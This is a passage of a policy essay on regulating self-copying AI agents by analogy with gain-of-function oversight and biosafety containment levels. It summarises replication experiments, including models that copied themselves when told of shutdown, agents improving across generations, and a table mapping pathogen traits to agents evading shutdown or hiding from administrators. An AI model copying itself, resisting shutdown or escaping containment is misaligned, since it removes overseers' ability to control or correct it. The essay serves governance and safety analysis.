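Of these experiments, only Fudan's and the open-weight part of Palisade's had a model install a copy of itself. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, calls Anthropic's talk of self-replication "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because Anthropic split the model across devices, which he considers unlike a worm or virus. That seems too strict a reason to exclude such agents from a rule, since the plant viruses mentioned earlier are still viruses. It is a better objection to the success rates, because researchers have not yet shown that a small model on cheap devices can complete the whole cycle by itself.

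Sceptics also point out how easy the break-ins were. Palisade planted the weaknesses in its test systems, and Zhou and Freeman left their simulated devices open to anyone who connected, so they call their result an upper bound on real-world success. This seriously limits what the tests show about office networks and data centres. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

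The objection is weaker for household devices, because many of them really are poorly protected. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Better protected systems are not entirely out of reach either, since Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests.

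BGR objects that the models in the first Fudan study were following orders. Obeying an instruction to copy oneself is different from deciding to escape, and there is little evidence that models will decide to escape. Pan and colleagues describe one system that copied itself without a direct instruction after reading that its operators would shut it down for an upgrade. However, they had asked it to maintain "persistent operation" during the upgrade, which comes close to asking for a copy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive when told it was being shut down, but this too happened in a simulation.

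The objection matters a great deal for predicting whether AI systems will rebel. It matters less for drafting a rule on replication, because a criminal can order an agent to copy itself. People wrote the Mirai malware and released it on purpose, which did not make it less of a problem.

Large file transfers are conspicuous, as the experts interviewed by Live Science argued, and this probably protects companies that monitor their networks. Households are much less protected, because few people watch their television's traffic and a file the size of Saxton's would not stand out among films. But if an attacker uses a model small enough to pass unnoticed, it is also likely to make mistakes. Zhou and Freeman think the smallest model that can complete the cycle is still too large for household devices to run, but that the gap is narrowing.

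The main dispute is over how soon they will meet. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have said summer 2027. Bailey also expects self-replicating models to appear but thinks they will mostly change who does the work of building such networks, since people already adapted Mirai to different devices by hand. An extrapolation like Anthropic's could easily be wrong by a year. A rule takes more than a year to draft and pass, so the difference between these forecasts should hardly affect whether to start drafting one.

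### Using test results in a rule

A pathogen's traits are fairly stable. Influenza evolves and laboratories alter strains, but a tuberculosis sample will behave much as it did last year, and one research group can rely on another's measurements. An AI agent's traits change with each new model, tool and prompt. For example, Fudan's results contrast with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested more capable models on similar tasks and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to draw out everything the models could do, but they cannot be sure because the companies did not publish enough detail about the supporting software.

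An agent may improve as it spreads. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents running a model with 9 billion parameters left notes for their successors. Their success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. A regulator who tested only the first generation would have seen about half the eventual success rate.

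A risk rating should therefore apply to a particular combination of model, tools, instructions and stored notes, and it should lapse when the developer changes any of them substantially. Rating the model alone, as biologists assign a risk group to a virus, makes little sense. Because testing every small change would be impractical, a developer could test the most capable combination it plans to offer and apply that rating to the weaker ones.

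Developers could use general benchmarks to decide which models need a full test, given the correlation in the Fudan study. But the threshold of 39 came from one set of supporting software and models released up to January 2025, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's system of yellow and red zones is the nearest thing AI has to risk groups. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which the laboratory updated in February 2026, began with seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, strategic deception and self-replication. These areas are rated separately, but the abilities work together. An agent needs some skill at cyber offence to get into other people's computers, and deception might help it stay there. A model with a moderate rating in all three areas could be more dangerous than one with a high rating in self-replication alone.

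Regulators should also be careful about concluding from failed trials that a system can't replicate. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row in about 6 per cent of cases, so some of the 21 systems that never replicated in the Fudan study may have been able to. An attacker can also try far more than ten times. A rule that exempts agents that fail a test should specify how many trials they must fail.

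Success rates are also hard to interpret because they do not give the reproduction number, R. Suppose an agent succeeds against one in three vulnerable computers, roughly the rate of the best Qwen model. If it finds three such computers before someone removes it, R is about 1, and if it finds thirty, R is about 10. But if only one computer in a hundred has a suitable weakness, the agent must try about 300 to make one copy. The tests measure only the success rate. A regulator would have to learn from people who study real networks how many computers are vulnerable and how many of those an agent would find before being removed. Both numbers will differ between a bank and a street of homes with TV boxes.

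Agents are even harder to grade when their model's weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can retest it when it adds a tool, and withdraw the tool if the result is bad. Once a developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls which tools people attach, and somebody may build better ones a year later. A rating given before publication would have to allow for future improvements, and there is no good way to estimate them.

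## Reviewing research that could create the capability: gain-of-function oversight

Regulators can grade a self-copying agent only after someone has built it. To act earlier, they have to judge research proposals, as US officials have been trying to do for pathogens since 2011. US officials have rewritten their rules on gain-of-function research several times, and the current version bans federal funding for some experiments.

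### From ferrets to a funding ban

By late 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had used NIH funding to alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. The wild virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

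Supporters thought the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines early. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the published method to make a weapon. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious disease institute, wrote in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began.

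H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile, the U.S. government introduced a review policy in March 2012. Reviewers could ask for a plan to reduce the risks, and if milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The rules that followed covered H5N1 and 14 other agents, according to Malakoff and Enserink's *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (2013).

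In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2017 the government replaced the pause with the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, which let a department fund such work after a special review. Only the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review process, and it did not publish its assessments.

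One disputed project shows how much depended on the wording of the rules. NIH-funded researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to its host, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Critics thought the 2014 pause and the P3CO review should both have applied. Others replied that the unmodified virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly decided that the project met neither set of criteria. The disagreement was partly about whether to judge the modified virus itself or only how it differed from the unmodified one.

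The COVID-19 pandemic, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident, brought these arguments to a much wider audience. In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace the earlier ones. It covered more experiments than they did but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

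The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and a suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's leadership asked its infectious disease institute to list projects that might qualify. Staff there shortened the list based on their own judgment of which projects qualified, until NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The pause covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

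### How the 2026 review works

Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The 2026 policy applies to any biological agent that can cause harm, and it defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
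4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A project also has to be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Examples in the policy include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm product. Smaller effects in several sectors can add up to a significant consequence, and the harm may come from information as well as from an organism.

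The government will not fund a project that meets this second condition and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes. If the project only "could potentially" lead to one, it counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define "substantial risk", although the difference between a ban and a review depends on it.

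Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must make an initial judgement in writing about whether the project meets either definition. If it might, they prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with a review committee at their institution. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee then write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment itself, not just laboratory security, so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

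Next the agency sends the documents to an independent third-party review body, which will serve the whole government. Its members are to include experts in fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It should finish its review within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if the review is expedited for an emergency or a matter critical to national security. The body makes a recommendation, but the agency still decides. Senator Paul's Risky Research Review Act would instead have a board vote on whether an agency could fund a project.

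Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative declarations, in which researchers state that their work raises no concerns. At the maximum rate, a researcher who made one false declaration a year for five years would have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75^5). But the policy sets no minimum, so the real chance could be much lower.

After the work begins, the institution's committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, whether or not the review body had examined it, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If such a result is not recognised and reported, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Institutions may also face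 claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain government money by making false statements, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

Most of this procedure does not seem to be running yet. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions, though an earlier passage of the policy allows 180 days for agency guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for guidance, and there was apparently no announcement of the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready, so some researchers have been waiting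 for more than a year to learn whether their work is dangerous.

### Mirror organisms, computer models and private money

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one. A mirror organism would be a microbe made from the opposite forms. Nobody has created one. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked and, in theory, threaten all life on Earth.

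A footnote to the first outcome puts the creation of mirror organisms under the funding ban. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet prohibited such research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether to do so now. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the footnote and says it matches the views of many scientists who had warned about mirror life. The footnote shows that a government can restrict a replicator before one exists, although this is easy while hardly anybody's livelihood depends on making one.

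The policy is much more permissive about computer work. Researchers may use software to design a new pathogen unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once they propose to make the pathogen. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

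The exemption for purely computational research makes sense for viruses, because a virus design on a computer can't infect anyone. Someone still has to order the DNA and grow the virus, and a regulator can intervene then. A self-copying agent has no such step, because the finished program is the replicator. A similar exemption in a rule for AI would exclude nearly everything the rule was meant to cover.

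The policy's reach also depends on federal funding. The drafters acknowledge in the first footnote that they would need legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by US organisations. A 2023 study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must also look for dangerous research it conducts with non-federal money, and report it every year. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that ignoring them may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

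### Objections from both sides

Scientists' most common complaint is that the policy is vague. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. The projects paused in 2025 lend some support to her concern, because they included work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and work on antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen.

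The pause is weaker evidence about the final policy, because NIH deliberately listed everything that might qualify and left the decisions for later. The U.S. government maintains that it does not intend to impede basic research or the development of vaccines and treatments, but this gives little help to a scientist who needs to know whether a particular experiment counts. Wain-Hobson replies more convincingly that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do, so somebody has to review the unclear cases individually. But reviewers still need a common standard. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a RAND working paper, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. Such criteria would make the broad scope easier to defend.

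Supporters of gain-of-function research also think the ban will lead to deaths. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun in August 2026 that the United States needs such research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The challenge is fair, but research can be useful without leading to a finished product. Some scientists cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that mutations identified in these studies help officials decide which vaccine strains to prepare and stockpile.

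Supporters of a complete ban object that the policy leaves a loophole. In the hostile commentary *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, Fleetwood points out that the same seven outcomes define both the prohibited category and the category still open to funding, and concludes that taxpayers will keep paying for experiments that make pathogens more harmful. His conclusion overlooks the requirement to modify such projects so that they don't become dangerous gain-of-function research. Still, a lenient reviewer could approve many projects, because nobody has defined a "substantial risk".

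A statute would be harder to reverse than a White House policy, and it could cover private laboratories. However, several bills described by the Congressional Research Service would only restrict federal funding. The Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act would suspend all federal research grants to any institution that conducts the banned research, regardless of who funds that research, but this would not deter companies that receive no grants. Opponents of tighter limits warn that scientists might move their work to more permissive countries. And if Congress wrote a poor definition into law, only Congress could correct it, whereas the White House science office must review the current policy at least every four years.

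### The seven outcomes in software

Each outcome has a rough counterpart in a self-copying agent.

| Outcome for a pathogen | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| More harmful effects | Ability to do more damage on each computer, such as encrypting its files |
| Disrupted immunity or weaker vaccines | Ability to defeat security software or get past patches |
| Resistance to treatment, or harder to detect | Ability to survive shutdown attempts or hide from administrators |
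| More stable, transmissible or easily spread | Longer persistence, faster copying or a higher success rate |
| Different host range | Ability to run on new kinds of hardware |
| More susceptible hosts | Weaker defences across many computers, for example through a hidden flaw in popular software |
| Return of an extinct agent | Restoration of an agent that people had removed everywhere |

Applied literally, the table would cover a lot of ordinary engineering. Developers shrink models to run on phones, which changes the models' host range, and they write server software to survive a restart. Reporting a security flaw may briefly make computers more susceptible, even though the report leads to a repair. The pathogen policy avoids some of this problem by considering only biological agents that can cause harm. An AI rule could similarly apply the table only to agents that can already copy themselves,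 or that fail at just one or two of the necessary steps.

Restoring an extinct agent is also far easier in software. Virologists had to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus to study it, but anyone with a saved copy of an AI agent can restart it. The last row would therefore make more sense as a duty not to run agents that an authority has ordered deleted.

More seriously, none of the table's seven outcomes directly describes turning something that can't copy itself into something that can, because pathogens can already reproduce. This change matters most for AI, so an AI rule needs an eighth outcome that covers turning an agent into a self-copying one. The closest precedent is mirror organisms, which the government added by name as a new kind of replicator.

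### A replication test under review

Suppose an AI company wants to find out whether its new model can copy itself. It plans to connect the model to software for running commands, put it on an isolated network of 20 computers with known weaknesses, and tell it to install itself on as many as it can. After 50 trials, the company would train the model on its successful attempts and test it again to estimate what a determined criminal could achieve.

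The research lead first has to declare whether the project might produce any of the eight outcomes. The 50 trials need review because the company might create a self-copying agent for the first time by connecting the model to its tools. Although the trials don't alter the model, this possibility makes them different from merely observing a natural virus, which virology doesn't count as gain-of-function research. The extra training more clearly needs review, because its purpose is to raise the success rate.

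Reviewers would have to ask what could happen if the isolated network failed or if the company published its methods. On that basis, the US policy would treat the trials as potentially dangerous research and prohibit the extra training. The research lead might argue that nothing on an isolated network could have serious consequences for society. If reviewers accepted that argument, they would have almost nothing to review, because a virologist could make it about any experiment in a high-security laboratory.

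The company then needs a review committee. Most of its own experts probably hold shares or have worked on the model, so it would have to recruit outsiders to meet the rule on conflicts of interest. The committee would find it hard to estimate the chance of an escape. Even in biology, where laboratories have decades of experience, no single body collects the data on accidents.

To satisfy the US policy, the company must also change the experiment. It could give the agent a harmless file to move instead of the weights, or install copies that lack the tools to copy themselves again. Each change makes the test safer but less informative. A test limited to one generation, for example, would not show the kind of improvement Anthropic saw in agents that left notes for their successors.

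The plan now goes to the independent body for up to 90 days. That is reasonable for a virus, which will be much the same in three months, but AI models improved so quickly in Palisade's tests that the proposal could be out of date by then. The body could approve a standard test once and let companies use it on later models if they kept to the same network, tools and limits. It would probably approve the 50 trials on these terms and refuse the extra training.

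Suppose that in the thirtieth trial the agent finds an unknown flaw and copies itself to the computer that records the results. The company must stop the agent at once and report within 24 hours. That deadline may be acceptable for reporting, but it would be far too long for stopping the agent. If every copy made another in 50 minutes, as fast as Palisade's best open-weight agent, 24 hours would allow 28 doublings, or about 270 million copies. A shortage of suitable computers would end the growth long before that, but the company still shouldn't delay stopping the agent, even for a committee to meet.

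### Halting, reviewing and paying

The duty to halt on an unexpected result therefore seems to carry over well to AI, if the halt is automatic and someone other than the agent controls it. It may suit AI better than biology, because when a model accidentally gains the ability to copy itself, there is no proposal to review, and the first warning would come from a test during or after training.

An AI company loses more by halting, however. A virologist pauses one project, whereas the company may have to withhold a product that took months to train, so it might prefer not to test for dangerous results. The US policy partly addresses this by penalising failure to recognise such results as well as failure to report them. An AI rule would need to go further and require regular tests, because a developer that never tests has no results to recognise. The tuberculosis researchers' experience shows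 why the rule should also set a deadline for deciding whether work can resume.

Independent review is useful in both fields because the people who know the work best usually want to continue it and may sincerely underestimate the danger. But a reviewer can be independent of the researcher without being independent of the government. The agencies that fund pathogen research will set up the new review body, and some of its members will be officials. The argument over NIH's list shows that political appointees and scientific staff can disagree about who should decide. The policy requires the body to name its members and publish an annual account of its recommendations. A body reviewing AI research could do the same without releasing dangerous details.

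Funding conditions would work poorly on large AI developers. They work on universities because losing federal grants for five years could close a laboratory. A large AI developer funds its research from investment and sales, so the same threat would have little effect. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) mocks the contrast between her regulated field and AI companies that have had containment breaches. Her complaint has some merit, although virology is less tightly regulated than she suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties outside the programme for listed dangerous agents.

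Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, asks whether comparable biological risks receive comparable oversight wherever they occur. An AI rule tied to government research funding would fail this test badly, because it would restrict a university group with a small open-weight model but not a company with a far more capable one. Governments could also attach conditions to their own purchases of AI, and a false declaration in a government contract might then lead to a False Claims Act case. But a developer could avoid those conditions by not selling to the government. A general duty would require a statute that applies regardless of who pays for the research.

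### When a ban removes the evidence

The US policy is based on the idea that some knowledge isn't worth the risk of obtaining it. Critics of the H5N1 experiments thought researchers could learn enough from safer methods, such as studying mutations in weakened viruses or using computer models. Supporters replied that these methods could only suggest what a virus might do, and that only a gain-of-function experiment could prove that a wild virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Both sides have a point, but the critics have an important advantage because if nobody makes the more transmissible virus, it will probably not exist unless nature produces it.

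This advantage mostly disappears with AI, because ordinary training may already have given the model the ability to copy itself. If the developer cancelled the test, a model with this ability would still have it, and the developer wouldn't know. The developer might then release the weights, and criminals would try to make the model copy itself on real computers. Strict review could therefore increase the danger if it discouraged companies from testing models they were going to release anyway.

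A rule that requires tests of existing abilities but restricts work that improves them would be hard to apply as a compromise, because testing can require such work. To see what an attacker could get from a model, evaluators often have to write better tools or train the model a little, and either step may create a more dangerous agent. But forbidding all such work would weaken the tests, and a weak test can make a capable model look safe.

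A regulator could let every developer test models with existing tools under an approved procedure, but allow only a few authorised laboratories to train models to replicate better. Health authorities set a precedent with smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world may keep. After testing an improved agent, the authorised laboratory would delete it and give the developer its success rate, the test conditions and the weaknesses it exploited, but not the tools or training data that improved it. Withholding these would make the results harder for other researchers to check, a problem the Fudan team had with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests. The regulator could reduce this problem by having a second authorised laboratory repeat the most important tests before the developer publishes any weights.

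## Setting containment levels for laboratories and test environments

The AI company in the previous example planned to run its trials on an isolated network, and a reviewer would want to know how isolated it would be. Microbiologists answer the equivalent question with biosafety levels, which specify, before any work starts, the doors, cabinets and clothing it requires. Anthropic borrowed the idea for AI in 2023 and has since dropped much of it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in their security tests had broken into real computer systems.

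### The four biosafety levels

The standard American manual on laboratory biosafety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 200 scientists and other professionals helped prepare this edition. Each biosafety level adds precautions to those of the level below. The table mostly follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

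| Level | Typical organism | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | K-12 strain of E. coli | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Salmonella | Limited access, health programme for staff | Biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create a fine spray | Self-closing doors |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled access, two layers of container for live material that leaves | Biosafety cabinet for all open work with live material, respirators where needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward |
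| BSL-4 | Marburg virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily inspections | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, sealed walls, floors and ceilings, separate ventilation |

Much of the design at the higher biosafety levels is based on the assumption that somebody will eventually make a mistake. Air flows into a BSL-3 laboratory, so laboratory air should not escape if somebody leaves a door ajar. A test network can work on the same principle by blocking every connection that nobody has specifically allowed. Then, if somebody forgets a setting, the connection stays blocked.

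CDC describes the manual as advisory but says some people use it as a regulation. In practice, the lead researcher proposes a level, and the institution's biosafety officer and biosafety committee check it. Under the NIH guidelines, this committee must have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. The same organism may need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

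Strict working practices can also substitute for some building features. University of South Carolina's *Biosafety Level 3 Appendix G-II-C*, which reproduces a passage of the NIH guidelines, acknowledges that many existing laboratories lack some of the building features recommended for level 3. It says such a laboratory may still do certain routine work if its staff follow the level 3 practices strictly.

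### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

An earlier edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* traces the four levels partly to a booklet that sorted pathogens into four classes by hazard. Laboratory workers had good reason to want such a scheme, since a 1976 survey cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counted 3,921 laboratory infections, about 4 per cent of them fatal.

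The debate over recombinant DNA added the idea of setting precautions for organisms that did not exist yet. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group had no evidence that either would hurt anyone, but they asked for a pause because nobody could estimate the risk.

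Seven months later, participants at the Asilomar meeting replaced the pause with containment matched to the estimated risk, which they graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, and advised against growing more than 10 litres of any culture that might make a harmful product. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that turned these grades into four levels of physical containment, combined with the use of weakened host organisms. The guidelines applied to researchers with NIH funding.

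NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with the K-12 strain or moved them to the lowest level. Several findings supported this. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene would rarely work in a bacterium by accident. By then, many laboratories had also worked with recombinant DNA for years without any known case of illness from it.

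The biologists did not have this evidence in 1974, so their caution was not necessarily an overreaction. The strict rules also helped them collect the evidence safely, since the polyoma experiment took place in a maximum-containment laboratory. The pause lasted less than two years.

An AI rule could start strict and relax in the same way, but the evidence for relaxing it would go out of date sooner. The K-12 strain barely changed between 1976 and 1982, so results from one laboratory held for the others and for later years. Any relaxation for an AI agent, like its risk rating, should cover only the combination of model and tools that someone has tested, and the regulator should be able to reverse it quickly. NIH could use a slow procedure because the research mostly looked less dangerous as scientists learned more, and there is no reason to expect the same of AI agents.

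### Why the WHO changed its manual

The risk of working with a pathogen also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) therefore calls it a misconception that a pathogen's risk group always matches the laboratory level it needs, so that a group 3 pathogen always needs a level 3 laboratory. The manual was first published in 1983 and for decades sorted pathogens into risk groups and laboratories into levels, and people came to assume that the two numbers matched.

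According to *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, a sealed culture of tuberculosis bacteria exposes workers to far less danger than breaking up a concentrated sample with sound waves, which can throw bacteria into the air. WHO (2021) notes that people did rapid COVID-19 tests outside laboratories, while growing the virus called for heightened precautions.

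Under the WHO's 2020 manual, each laboratory therefore assesses the risks of its own work. Staff gather information about the organism, the procedures, the equipment and the people. They estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be, decide what risk is acceptable, choose precautions, and review the result when anything changes. But every laboratory must meet a set of core requirements, however small the risk. The manual adds heightened control measures for riskier work and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work.

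Cost was part of the reason. A laboratory with an unreliable electricity supply may be unable to run a BSL-3 ventilation system, and the WHO did not want such laboratories to give up diagnostic tests they could do safely in a simpler room. This reason does not apply to a large AI developer, which can easily afford a separate test network.

The point about procedures does apply to AI. A model answering multiple-choice questions about hacking without access to tools needs much less containment than the same model given a command line and told to break into other computers.

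The weakness of assessing each test is that an inspector can check whether a laboratory has two doors much more easily than whether a risk assessment was honest. The WHO lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of laboratory exposures. An AI rule could reduce this problem by following the WHO's structure, which sets a short list of requirements that no assessment can remove and uses assessments to decide any further ones.

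### How pathogens have escaped

The SARS virus stopped spreading among the public in July 2003, and over the following ten months it escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus fell ill because SARS virus had contaminated his samples. In Taiwan, a scientist caught the virus while cleaning up leaked waste in a maximum-containment laboratory. Neither infected anyone else.

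The Beijing escape was worse. Researchers at China's national virology institute worked outside the high-containment area with SARS virus that a chemical treatment was supposed to have killed. Apparently nobody had properly checked that the treatment worked. One infected researcher passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse. The outbreak reached nine known cases before health officials stopped it.

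In August 2007 cattle in Surrey, in southern England, caught foot-and-mouth disease. The strain was an old one found only in laboratories, so investigators looked to nearby Pirbright, where a government-funded institute shared a site with the vaccine manufacturer Merial. They concluded that live virus had probably entered the drains in waste water and leaked into the soil through damaged old pipes during heavy rain. Construction lorries then carried the mud past the first infected farm. People at the site had known the pipes needed work, but the organisations had argued over who should pay.

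No pathogen in these cases got through a barrier that was working as designed. The SARS escapes fit a general pattern, since a review cited by WHO found that human factors, rather than equipment failures, caused most of the recent laboratory infections. The WHO's manual accordingly describes the best laboratory as "only as good as its least competent worker". Pirbright is a partial exception because the pipes were broken, although people had decided not to mend them.

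The Beijing case seems the most useful for AI tests. The researchers chose precautions that were adequate for a dead virus, but nobody had verified the step that was supposed to kill it.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a voluntary policy built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic defined those signs as success at half of a set of test tasks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put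 adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) inherited the best feature of biosafety levels, which is that people agree on the precautions before they need them. They also inherited the confusion that the WHO had just tried to clear up, because "ASL" referred both to a kind of model and to a set of safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards.

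The same revision changed autonomous replication from a trigger to a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards but does not itself require stronger ones. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that replication at the level first considered justified ASL-3 safeguards.

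Removing the trigger may well have been right. ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, and an agent that can install itself on a second server would not necessarily help a terrorist much. But NIH relaxed its guidelines after experiments whose results other scientists could examine, whereas Anthropic reported in its changelog only that it had changed its mind. The company also did not introduce a lower set of safeguards designed for replication, such as stricter isolation during tests.

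A smaller change in May 2025 is more worrying where self-copying models are concerned. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the standard mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons, where the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected this risk. That argument may not hold for a model that can copy itself, because a single theft could be enough for it to spread.

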